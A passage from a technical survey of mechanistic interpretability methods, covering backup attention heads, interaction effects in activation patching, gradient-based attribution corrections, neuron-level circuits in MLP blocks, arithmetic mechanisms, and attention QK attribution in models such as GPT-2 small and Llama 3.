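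Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they named backup name movers, had taken over the copying. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the test with their own prompts and measured a drop of 0.28 from a logit difference of 2.57. Removing the three name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the 11 individual effects would suggest.

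Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some values to zero and so rewards a model for coping with missing parts. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without any dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and measured the importance of every attention and MLP block in two ways:

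- The direct effect is what the block's own output contributes to the logit of the model's top answer, with the final normalisation factor held fixed.
- The total effect is how much that logit changes when the researcher replaces the block's output with its value on another prompt and lets all later layers recompute. McGrath and colleagues averaged this over 15 other prompts.

In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a block should also disrupt later blocks that depend on it. In one example, after the researchers ablated the attention block in layer 18, the attention block in layer 20 contributed much more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less after an attention block that promoted the answer was ablated.

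In the middle layers, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablation alone would therefore make a block that contributes 1.0 logit appear to contribute about 0.3. The response was also regular, and at layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between a block's direct effect and the later compensation explained 92% of the variance.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show why a total effect of zero is ambiguous. A unit $x$ normally has the value $u$, and the output is $y = x + f(x, u)$, where $f$ is the response of later layers. If $f = -x$, later layers cancel the unit's value, and $y$ is 0 whether or not the unit is ablated. If $f$ is 0 when the unit is intact and $u$ when it is ablated, later layers replace the missing value, and $y$ is $u$ in both conditions. Ablating $x$ leaves the output unchanged in both cases, although the intact unit contributes nothing to the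 output in the first case and all of it in the second.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole blocks and acknowledged that this was probably too coarse. Studying individual heads in GPT-2 small separates two responses to the loss of the name movers. Backup heads attend more to "Mary" and copy it more, while negative heads attend less to "Mary" and suppress it less. Both changes raise the right answer's logit, and McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the repair to the two negative heads. Layer 10 contains one negative head and four of the backup heads, so its attention output would show their combined gain but not its two sources. Normalisation also contributes to the repair, because removing a unit changes the factor that rescales everything else.

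Redundancy also affects how researchers judge a finished circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* describes a model that runs two identical subcircuits, either of which can produce the answer. A circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful but omits half the mechanism. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) states more generally that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness includes only one connection from each such either-or arrangement. Rewarding small, faithful circuits therefore favours leaving backups out.

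### The same output from different causes

A head's output depends on where it attends and what it copies from there. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on "Mary", the content it copies from there is worth 4.0 logits, and everything else it attends to is worth nothing. The head then contributes 0.8 × 4.0 = 3.2 logits. If it contributes only 1.6 logits on a second prompt, its attention to "Mary" may have halved (0.4 × 4.0), or the content at "Mary" may have halved (0.8 × 2.0). A researcher who sees only the head's output can't tell whether to look for whatever altered its queries or keys, or for a change in what earlier layers wrote at "Mary".

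Wang and colleagues found a real case of this. Four earlier heads normally steer the name movers away from "John". When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with values from sentences in which the two people had swapped roles, the average logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The attention patterns showed that the name movers had switched their attention to "John" and copied it. A researcher who saw only the name movers' outputs might have supposed instead that earlier layers had changed what they stored at each name. With only the combined output of a layer's 12 heads, a researcher would not even know which heads had changed.

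### When do single effects add up?

Let $E(S)$ be the fall in the output measure when a researcher patches every unit in a set $S$ at once. For two units,

$$E(\{A,B\}) = E(A) + E(B) + I(A,B)$$

The interaction term $I(A,B)$ is whatever the two single effects leave unexplained. It separates the earlier examples:

| Arrangement | Patch A | Patch B | Patch both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
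| A adds 2.0 and B subtracts 1.8 | 2.0 | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Either unit is enough to supply 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The model needs both units to supply 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |

When the effects of units in a block merely cancel each other, the total effect is misleading, but testing each head separately gives correct results and is enough to reveal the mechanism. When units interact, testing them one at a time gives a wrong or incomplete picture, however small the units are, so the researcher has to patch combinations of them.

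Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove the general version, which has one interaction term for every subset $T$ of two or more units:

$$E(S) = \sum_{u \in S} E(u) + \sum_{T \subseteq S,\ |T| \ge 2} I(T)$$

The total effect of the 26 heads in the indirect object circuit has more than 67 million terms. Patching all the heads at once measures this total but doesn't separate the terms.

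The interaction between two heads in the same block is zero if either patch leaves its head's output unchanged. It is also zero if the rest of the model responds additively, as a linear function does, so that changing one head has the same effect whatever the other head outputs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove corresponding conditions for the interaction between a single unit and all the information that bypasses it. They also show that this interaction can be large only if changing the prompt greatly changes both the unit and that information, and the model's response is strongly curved.

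When units are in different layers, their separate effects may not add up to their joint effect, even if every step is linear. Suppose that A adds 1.0 to the logit directly, and that B copies A's output and adds another 1.0. Removing A lowers the logit by 2.0, because B then has nothing to copy. Removing B lowers it by 1.0, and removing both lowers it by 2.0. The separate effects add up to 3.0 because they count the route through B twice, so the interaction is 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.0.

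Interactions stay small when the two prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by noising and by denoising. The two rankings would be the same if there were no interaction. They correlated at 0.919 when the second prompt only swapped the two names, but at 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. Testing circuit-finding methods on small programs compiled into transformers, a common practice, can give false reassurance because 99 of 129 such programs had practically no interaction.

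In the real model, the terms can be large enough that ablating more heads lowers the logit difference less. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered it by about 4.7, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, so removing the other 118 raised it by about one logit.

Pairs of heads in the circuit can interact very differently. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) examines ten of the circuit's heads and scores each pair separately for synergy, where heads have an effect together that they lack apart, and for redundancy. Pairing heads that detect the repeated name with heads that steer attention away from it gave scores of 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy. Pairing two kinds of head that both detect the repetition gave zero for synergy and 0.226 for redundancy. Ablating either of the name movers 9.9 and 10.0 alone had almost no effect, although both had clear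 effects in pairs.

### How fast estimates miss important units

So far, every effect has come from actually patching or ablating the unit. Attribution patching, the gradient-based shortcut for fine-grained studies, instead assumes that the output measure $m$ follows a straight line as a value $z$ changes from $z_1$ to $z_2$:

$$m(z_2) - m(z_1) \approx (z_2 - z_1) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}\right|_{z = z_1}$$

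Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified two situations in which this estimate misses units that matter, and proposed an improved method, AtP\*, with a correction for each.

The first situation is saturated attention. Suppose an attention head splits its weight between two words, and the first word's score is 8 higher than the second's. The softmax gives the first word a weight of 0.9997, where the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.000335. If the patch makes the scores equal, the weight falls to 0.5, but the linear approximation gives a fall of only 8 × 0.000335, or about 0.003. An important query or key therefore looks irrelevant. The correction recomputes the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only from the attention pattern onwards. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

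The second is cancellation between routes. Suppose that a unit raises the logit by 2.0 directly and lowers it by 1.8 through a later layer, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient puts the indirect effect at −2.0, the estimated total is zero. The correction, GradDrop, repeats the calculation once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves 2.0, while the other repetitions still give zero. GradDrop then adds the absolute values from all the repetitions and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model, this gives 2.0/11 = 0.18. The closeness to 0.2 is a coincidence, but a score above zero lets the unit reach the shortlist for proper patching.

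Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For queries, keys and other attention values, the softmax correction accounted for most of the improvement. GradDrop corrected the rankings of a few neurons that the original estimate had badly misranked. Two of the three clearest cases were neurons with direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as one would expect from cancellation.

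The accuracy of these estimates depends on granularity. Patching a single neuron or head makes a small change, which a straight line can approximate well. Replacing a whole layer's output makes a larger change, so Kramár and colleagues suggest using ordinary patching for layers. They did not test attribution patching there.

AtP\* is now one of several gradient methods. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the best average performer on the MIB benchmark is EAP-IG-inputs, which scores connections instead of units and uses integrated gradients. This means it averages the slope over several points, which handles saturation without a special correction. In the example above, the slopes at score differences of 7.2, 5.6, 4.0, 2.4 and 0.8 average 0.0624, and multiplying by 8 gives the true fall of 0.50. In practice, the method moves gradually from one prompt's input to the other's, so the score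 may not change in such even steps.

Better gradients do not solve the problem of dormant backups. Gong and colleagues prove that while the main units are working, a backup can look identical to an irrelevant unit in its activation, its gradient and its single-ablation effect. They then tested how well different methods pick out GPT-2 small's eight backup name mover heads, measured by the probability that a random backup ranks above a random other head, where guessing would score 0.5.

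| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | 0.581 |
| Ablating one head at a time | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | 0.650 |
| AtP\* with GradDrop | 0.665 |
| Growth in ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.941 |

Gong and colleagues' method, in the last row, measures each head's ablation effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranks heads by the increase. Doing the same with AtP\* scores works almost as well, at 0.938, so most of the gain comes from the second measurement. But the researcher must already know which heads to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, which did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

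## What do individual neurons show that a whole MLP block does not?

Researchers who split attention blocks into heads have often left MLP blocks whole. Those who wanted smaller units mostly trained sparse autoencoders, because circuits built from single neurons seemed to need far too many neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced much of this problem to earlier comparisons that had treated the coordinates of the MLP output as neurons. They instead used the MLP activations, one matrix multiplication earlier, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller.

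### One matrix multiplication earlier

Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, using a benchmark that Marks and colleagues published in 2025. Each example pairs two sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The secretary near the cars" and "The secretaries near the cars". They measured the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one, which for the plural opening is "have" minus "has". In the simplest of the four tasks, the verb directly follows the subject. In two others, a phrase or a relative clause separates them, and in the last, the verb is inside a relative clause.

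For each task, the researchers scored every unit on 300 training pairs with integrated gradients, kept the highest-scoring units as the circuit, and mean-ablated the rest. They then measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 new pairs. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, meaning that none of the behaviour remains when the circuit itself is ablated. They repeated this for circuits of many sizes and for several kinds of unit, including MLP activations, MLP outputs and SAE features. Each circuit contained one kind of unit, so a circuit of MLP neurons accounts for the MLP blocks' contribution and leaves the attention heads intact.

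The hundredfold difference is surprising because the MLP output is just the activations multiplied by a fixed matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, each block has 14,336 activations and 4,096 output coordinates, so the smaller circuits came from the larger pool of candidates. A little algebra shows how this can happen. Let $g$ be the gradient of the output measure with respect to the MLP output, and let $\Delta n_u$ be the change in neuron $u$ between the two sentences. To a first approximation, the effect of the whole block is

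$$\sum_u \Delta n_u \,(g \cdot w^{\text{out}}_u) \;=\; \sum_c g_c \,\Delta y_c, \qquad \Delta y_c = \sum_u \Delta n_u\, w^{\text{out}}_{u,c}$$

The left side divides the effect among neurons, and the right side divides the same total among output coordinates. Suppose a single neuron produces the whole effect of 2.0 logits, and its output vector spreads that effect evenly over all 4,096 coordinates. On the left, one term is 2.0 and the others are zero. On the right, every term is about 0.0005, so a circuit needs about 3,700 coordinates to capture 90% of the effect.

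Arora and colleagues suggest an explanation of this kind, that the MLP activations have a privileged basis and the output coordinates do not. This fits the scores, which were more extreme for MLP activations than for the other kinds of unit. The measuring point also affected where the important units seemed to be. The top-scoring output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers, while the top-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model.

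The neurons' positions and responses also fit the task. In a 500-unit circuit for sentences like the one about the secretaries, the important neurons at the subject were mostly in middle layers and responded to singular or plural nouns. Those at the last word before the verb were in very late layers and responded to the form of the upcoming verb. One neuron in layer 17 fires on plural nouns in several languages. Others respond less consistently across languages. One in layer 19 fires negatively on English plural subjects, but positively on what seem to be plural forms of the Spanish and Portuguese verbs for "to be able to".

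The result held in two other models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 2B model, circuits made of activations were again about 100 times smaller than circuits made of outputs, and in both models the activation circuits performed nearly as well as SAE features. In Llama, activations also kept their advantage over outputs when the researchers scored units without a paired sentence and when they used zero ablation.

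None of this required a special tool. In the Hugging Face code for Llama, the final projection of the MLP block is its own module, so an ordinary pre-hook on it collects the activations. Earlier researchers could have measured there too. The hundredfold difference is therefore a case where the choice of which values to measure affected the conclusion, even though both sets were easy to collect.

Recovering an MLP block's neurons from its output alone is harder than recovering them from its input and output together. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, one per active neuron, so the vectors a learned dictionary finds can be compared with the true ones. On average, a transcoder, which also uses the block's input, found vectors with a 53% higher cosine similarity to the true ones than an SAE trained on the output did.

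### How much did the attribution method contribute?

The hundredfold difference cannot come from the scoring method, because Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients at both measuring points. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. They closed this gap by switching to RelP, a scoring method they developed at the same time as Jafari and colleagues (2025).

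RelP also multiplies the change in a neuron by a gradient, but it simplifies the model before computing the gradient:

1. It treats each normalisation factor and each attention pattern as a constant, fixed at its value for the current sentence.
2. Llama's nonlinearity multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1. RelP fixes that factor too.
3. At the product of the two readings in a gated neuron, RelP halves the gradient.

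The third step prevents double counting. Suppose a neuron's two readings are 2 and 3 and the fixed factor is 1, so its activation is 6. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives 2 × 3 and 3 × 2, which add to 12. Halving restores the correct total of 6. Without this step, the credit would double every time a path went through a gated MLP.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement tasks. RelP needs one backward pass, whereas the researchers used ten for integrated gradients. They used the simplified model only for scoring and tested every circuit in the original model.

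RelP also improved the circuits made of MLP outputs, so neurons are seen as poor units partly because of a weak scoring method. RelP's advantage seems to depend on granularity. On the MIB benchmark, where the units are whole heads and MLP blocks, the RelP circuits for Llama 3.1 deviated from perfect faithfulness by 0.08 on average, the same as those from attribution patching on connections. RelP also holds attention patterns constant, so it gives a score of zero to any neuron that matters only by changing where a later head attends.

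### From Dallas to Austin

A faithful circuit of 200 neurons may still be impossible to understand, so Arora and colleagues also looked for intermediate steps of reasoning. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had studied the same kind of question in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features for the intermediate step, Texas. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

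Arora and colleagues traced the Dallas question to 257 neurons. They picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups that match the categories of Lindsey and colleagues. One group responds to Texas, for example, and another promotes the names of capitals. They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant and checked how the model's answer changed. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state. Every group except the one for the concept of a state could change the model's top answer in a way that fitted its supposed role.

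Changing the strength of a single neuron in layer 23 was enough to switch the model's answer from the capital to the state ("Texas" instead of "Austin") in most of the 50 questions. The neuron is described as responding to the word "is" in text about state capitals. Patching the whole layer 23 MLP block could have shown that the block matters, but not that one of its 14,336 neurons has so much control over the last step, from state to capital.

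The case is weaker as a complete account of how the model answers. The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, left 234 unexplained, and excluded 12 neurons that were active on every task. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Do learned features still add anything?

If neurons work this well, the reason to train a transcoder is less clear. Shabalin and Piotrowski took up this question in response to Arora and colleagues. They compared the features of 13 published transcoders with the neurons of the original models and found that many features were nearly copies of neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of a single neuron.

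In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of a transcoder's dictionary, depending on model size. They were active much more often than other features, so they accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity. In early layers they were usually rare. In one layer studied closely, a neuron feature typically fired about a third as often as its neuron and on a subset of the same texts, as if the transcoder had kept only the neuron's clearest cases.

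Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders by replacing each MLP block with a sparse version that used either the block's most active neurons or a transcoder. They measured the effect on the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-word probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. At first the neurons did badly, as Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had reported. After Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one linear map to correct the sparse output, the neurons preserved the predictions better than the transcoders did, although they still reproduced the block's output vector less accurately. Some of what the transcoders reproduced therefore seems to have had little influence on the predictions.

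Transcoders did better than individual neurons on narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers looked for a unit that detects the phrase and checked whether the phrase was present where that unit fired most strongly. The phrase was present for 76% of the phrases with transcoder features and for almost none with neurons. In the layer studied in Gemma 3 4B, no neuron was specific to "red". Three neurons that also respond to other things were active instead, and the transcoder combined small groups of neurons into clean "red" features. Single neurons were also harder to interpret at moderate activations than at their strongest ones.

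Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses the phrase and colour features. Their results support reading late layers neuron by neuron, focusing on the strongest activations, but give much less support for doing this in early layers. The results cover in detail only dense models of up to 27 billion parameters.

### Removing neurons from the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP blocks in their circuit for the Mary and John sentence, and later automatic methods usually kept or removed each block as a whole. In *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) searched the same model, GPT-2 small, at several levels of granularity at once.

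Their method gives a mask $m$ between 0 and 1 to every attention block, MLP block, head, hidden neuron and output coordinate, about 55,000 masks in all. During training, each unit's value is a blend of its values on the original prompt and on an altered prompt with a different answer:

$$h = m\,h_{\text{original}} + (1 - m)\,h_{\text{altered}}$$

Training adjusts the masks to keep the predictions close to the full model's, keep the right name ahead of the wrong one by a set margin, and push as many masks as possible towards zero. At the end, every mask becomes 0 or 1, and switching off a block switches off everything in it.

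Haider and colleagues compared the result with edge pruning, a method from Bhaskar and colleagues (2024) that removes connections between components.

| Indirect object task, GPT-2 small | Edge pruning | Multi-granular node pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads removed | 43.1% | 76.4% |
| MLP blocks removed | 0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden MLP neurons removed | 0% | 73.6% |
| MLP output coordinates removed | 0% | 59.9% |
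| Connections removed | 94.8% | 93.7% |
| Accuracy | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| Logit difference | 3.62 | 5.01 |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0.169 | 0.466 |

Edge pruning's zeros arise largely because it treats each MLP block as one node. It can remove a neuron only by disconnecting the whole block, and it disconnected none of the 12. Much of node pruning's reduction came from removing six whole blocks. Within the other six, it removed 47% of the hidden neurons but only 20% of the output coordinates. This agrees with Arora and colleagues' finding, from a different method and model, that the work of an MLP block divides more cleanly among hidden neurons than among output coordinates.

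The smaller circuit chooses between the two names about as accurately as the larger one, but its probabilities over the whole vocabulary are further from the full model's. A KL divergence of 0.466 means that the probability the full model gives its likely next words is, as a geometric average, about 1.6 times what the circuit gives them. For edge pruning, the ratio is about 1.2. Some of the removed neurons therefore affect the model's prediction without affecting which name is more probable.

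The circuit's logit difference of 5.01 is also suspiciously high. Wang and colleagues measured 3.56 for the full GPT-2 small on their own version of the task, so the circuit probably favours the right name more strongly than the model does. The method encourages this because its required margin rewards a large lead. The higher logit difference probably also means that the circuit is missing something the model does. Node pruning removed every attention head in layer 11, including the negative name mover 11.10, which normally lowers the right name's logit.

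Removed neurons keep their values from the altered prompt, so the experiment shows only that the model does not need most hidden neurons to tell the two names apart. It may still need them to process the sentence.

Finer pruning increased the KL divergence much more on one task than on another. When GPT-2 small had to complete a range of years with a later year, node pruning removed 91% of the hidden neurons with a KL divergence of 0.048, compared with 0.044 for edge pruning. On a task about matching pronouns to names, node pruning removed the same share of neurons, but the divergence was 0.337, compared with 0.070 for edge pruning.

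### Two things called a neuron

Haider and colleagues describe both the hidden units and the output coordinates as neurons, and report them in separate columns. Other studies report only one kind, and readers have to work out which. CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits, makes the choice an explicit setting. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe its two options:

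| Setting | What counts as an MLP neuron | Number per block in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|
| `mlp_out` (default) | A coordinate of the vectors that the block reads from and writes to the residual stream | 768 |
| `post_act` | A hidden unit after the nonlinearity | 3,072 |

CircuitKIT uses the coarser option by default. Seth and colleagues chose it because it takes less computation and describes attention and MLP blocks in units of the same size, but they note that most interpretability researchers use "MLP neuron" to mean a hidden unit. Unless the user changes the setting, a neuron-level circuit from CircuitKIT will therefore be made of residual stream coordinates. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, circuits made of such units had to be 100 times larger.

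### Arithmetic as a circuit and as a bag of heuristics

In arithmetic, studying individual neurons instead of whole MLP blocks led to a new explanation as well as a smaller circuit. Stolfo and colleagues (2023) had identified the components that language models use to answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) first repeated this kind of analysis, mainly in Llama 3 8B, and found the same overall structure. A few attention heads copy information about the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96.

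That circuit is almost complete by the usual standard, but it does not show how the MLP blocks get from 226 and 68 to 158. They could be using something like the column subtraction taught in schools, memorised answers, or some other method.

Nikankin and colleagues then patched individual neurons at the final position. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operator were important only for that operator, so the researchers treated the single circuit of components as four circuits of neurons, one per operator.

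Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots had simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between about 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a result with a particular remainder, to a digit pattern, or to two equal inputs. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. It counted a match if the prompts that most activated a neuron overlapped enough with those the rule predicted. Each neuron adds a little to the logits of many possible answers, and the right answer gets the largest total. The researchers call this a bag of heuristics, and conclude that the models neither follow a general algorithm nor simply memorise the answers.

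Ablation supported this explanation. Switching off all neurons that follow one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that the rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell by less. The explanation also helped explain the model's mistakes. Prompts that the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total.

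Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama 3 models use many of the same neurons for arithmetic problems written in symbols, in Python code and as word problems. When Llama 3 8B solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying random neurons corrected almost none. However, the copied activations may already contain the answer, so the result shows that they are enough to produce it but doesn't explain why those neurons had the wrong values in the failed run.

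The heuristics may be less disordered than the word "bag" suggests. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports a small study of neurons in Llama 3 8B that handle the units, tens or hundreds digit of a number. Many of these neurons had patterns like those Nikankin and colleagues described, so the heuristics may be parts of a digit-by-digit procedure.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed account of addition in Llama 3.1 8B. They began at a coarse level, patching the residual stream on questions such as "What is six months after August?" They could patch in a different month or number of months just before the MLP block in layer 18, and a different result just after it. The block evidently combines the two inputs, and further patching showed that it adds them as ordinary numbers. In this example, it adds six and eight to get 14, which later layers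 turn into February.

They then looked for the neurons in that block that write mainly to the part of the stream holding the sum, and found 28 out of 14,336. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the block's other neurons to zero lowered it to 86%. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features matching these neurons in three transcoders, and ablating those features' contributions lowered accuracy from 94% to 31%.

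The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond periodically to the sum, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A neuron with period 5, for example, responds similarly to sums of 2, 7 and 12. Within a group, the neurons' output vectors add up to something like the hand of a clock, whose angle for a sum $s$ and period $T$ is $360° \times s/T$. For 18 + 4 = 22, the hand points to 144° on the period-5 clock, 72° on the period-10 clock and 36° on the period-20 clock. Among sums below 100, those three angles also fit 2, 42, 62 and 82, but the period-50 clock rules them out. The groups with short periods help distinguish nearby sums. When the researchers switched off just the two neurons with period 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers that were odd when the correct sum was even, or even when it was odd.

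Nikankin and colleagues would classify a neuron that fires when the sum leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5 as following a heuristic. Feucht and colleagues would describe it as one of several neurons that together compute the sum modulo 5. Both descriptions can be correct, because the first is about a single neuron and the second is about the group. The second is also narrower, since it covers one block and one operator, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods. For this block, at least, studying the whole block showed where the addition happens and studying individual neurons showed its components, but the researchers saw how the block adds only when they considered the neurons in groups.

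## What do heads, queries and keys show that attention outputs do not?

To explain an attention block, a researcher must know which positions it draws on and why. The attention output shows neither, because it sums the outputs of all the heads, and each head's output is already a mixture of values from several positions.

### The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the Mary and John task back from the output to the names. They first found the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They sorted the 26 heads they found into seven classes, one of which is the S-inhibition heads, where "S" stands for the subject, here "John".

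| Class | Attends from | Attends to | Where its output takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | First "John" | Keys of the induction heads |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Values of the S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Second "John" | Queries of the name movers |
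| Name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | Logits (raise "Mary") |
| Negative name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | Logits (lower "Mary") |
| Backup name movers | Final "to" | Mostly names | Logits, mainly when the name movers are missing |

The first three classes detect that "John" has occurred before. The S-inhibition heads carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name movers attend less to "John" and so copy "Mary".

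Wang and colleagues found that the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the right name, and that the more weight a head put on a name, the more it raised that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). To test whether these heads copy names in general, they computed what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

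The S-inhibition heads pass on two things, the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence, and the position matters more. When the researchers patched the induction and duplicate token heads to indicate a different position, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

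A researcher with only the block outputs could have found that the attention blocks in layers 7 and 8, which contain the four S-inhibition heads, matter at the final "to". The researcher would have had much more difficulty working out that these blocks matter because they change where heads in layers 9 and 10 attend, or that the useful part of their output is mainly information about a position.

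The detailed account, in which the model finds the answer by rejecting the repeated name, also predicts that repeating "Mary" as well will cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about "John" did not have this effect. They point out that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

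The circuit is still incomplete. A search for the most damaging sets of heads to remove found some that left the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 logits apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

The last column of the table distinguishes queries, keys and values because a head does two separate jobs. Substituting the definitions of the query and key into the attention score gives

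$$s_{ij} = \frac{\hat{x}_i^\top W_{QK}\, \hat{x}_j}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

and doing the same for the head's output gives

$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, \hat{x}_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

One matrix, called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and another, called the OV circuit, determines what it copies from there. Many newer models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the attention score between two words also depends on the distance between them.

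The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in each of the two vectors when the other is fixed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the final "to" has a strength of 2 along a direction for "a name comes next", and "Mary" has a strength of 3 along a direction for "this is a name". If the head's matrix (including the division by $\sqrt{64}$) gives this pair of directions a coefficient of 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.0 to the score. After the softmax, "Mary" gets $e^{3.0}$, or about 20, times the weight of an otherwise identical word that is not a name. If either direction is absent, the pair adds nothing, so explaining why a head attends somewhere requires looking at both positions.

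In the indirect object circuit, information enters later heads through their queries, keys and values. Previous token heads affect the keys of induction heads, while S-inhibition heads affect the query that name movers use at the final word. These two links would look alike to a researcher who could patch a later head's whole input but not its query, key and value separately.

### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

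Circuits of learned features usually leave out where heads attend. Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found the Texas features in the Dallas question, used attribution graphs, in which the nodes are features and an edge gives one feature's contribution to another. They computed the edges with every attention pattern fixed at its value for the current prompt.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same kind of graph, replaces each MLP block with a transcoder plus a correction for the transcoder's error on that prompt, then detaches the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the gradient calculation. The resulting model is linear in its features, so a backward pass from any node divides that node's input exactly among earlier nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026) takes the same approach with a diffusion model that processes images and text together.

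The researchers freeze the attention patterns because this makes the calculation linear, not because they lack access to them, as might be the case with a fast attention implementation. As a result, the graph can show that a head carried "Mary" to the end of the sentence but not why the head attended to "Mary". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), by the Anthropic team behind these graphs, says that this omission made the graphs useless for many prompts. The team's follow-up method adds two calculations.

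The first, QK attribution, explains an attention score. A sparse autoencoder writes the vector at each position as a sum of feature directions $d_m$ with strengths $f_m$, plus a constant vector and an error. Putting both sums into the bilinear formula and multiplying out gives

$$\hat{x}_i^\top W_{QK}\,\hat{x}_j = \sum_{m,n} f_m(i)\, f_n(j)\; d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n \;+\; \text{terms with a constant or an error}$$

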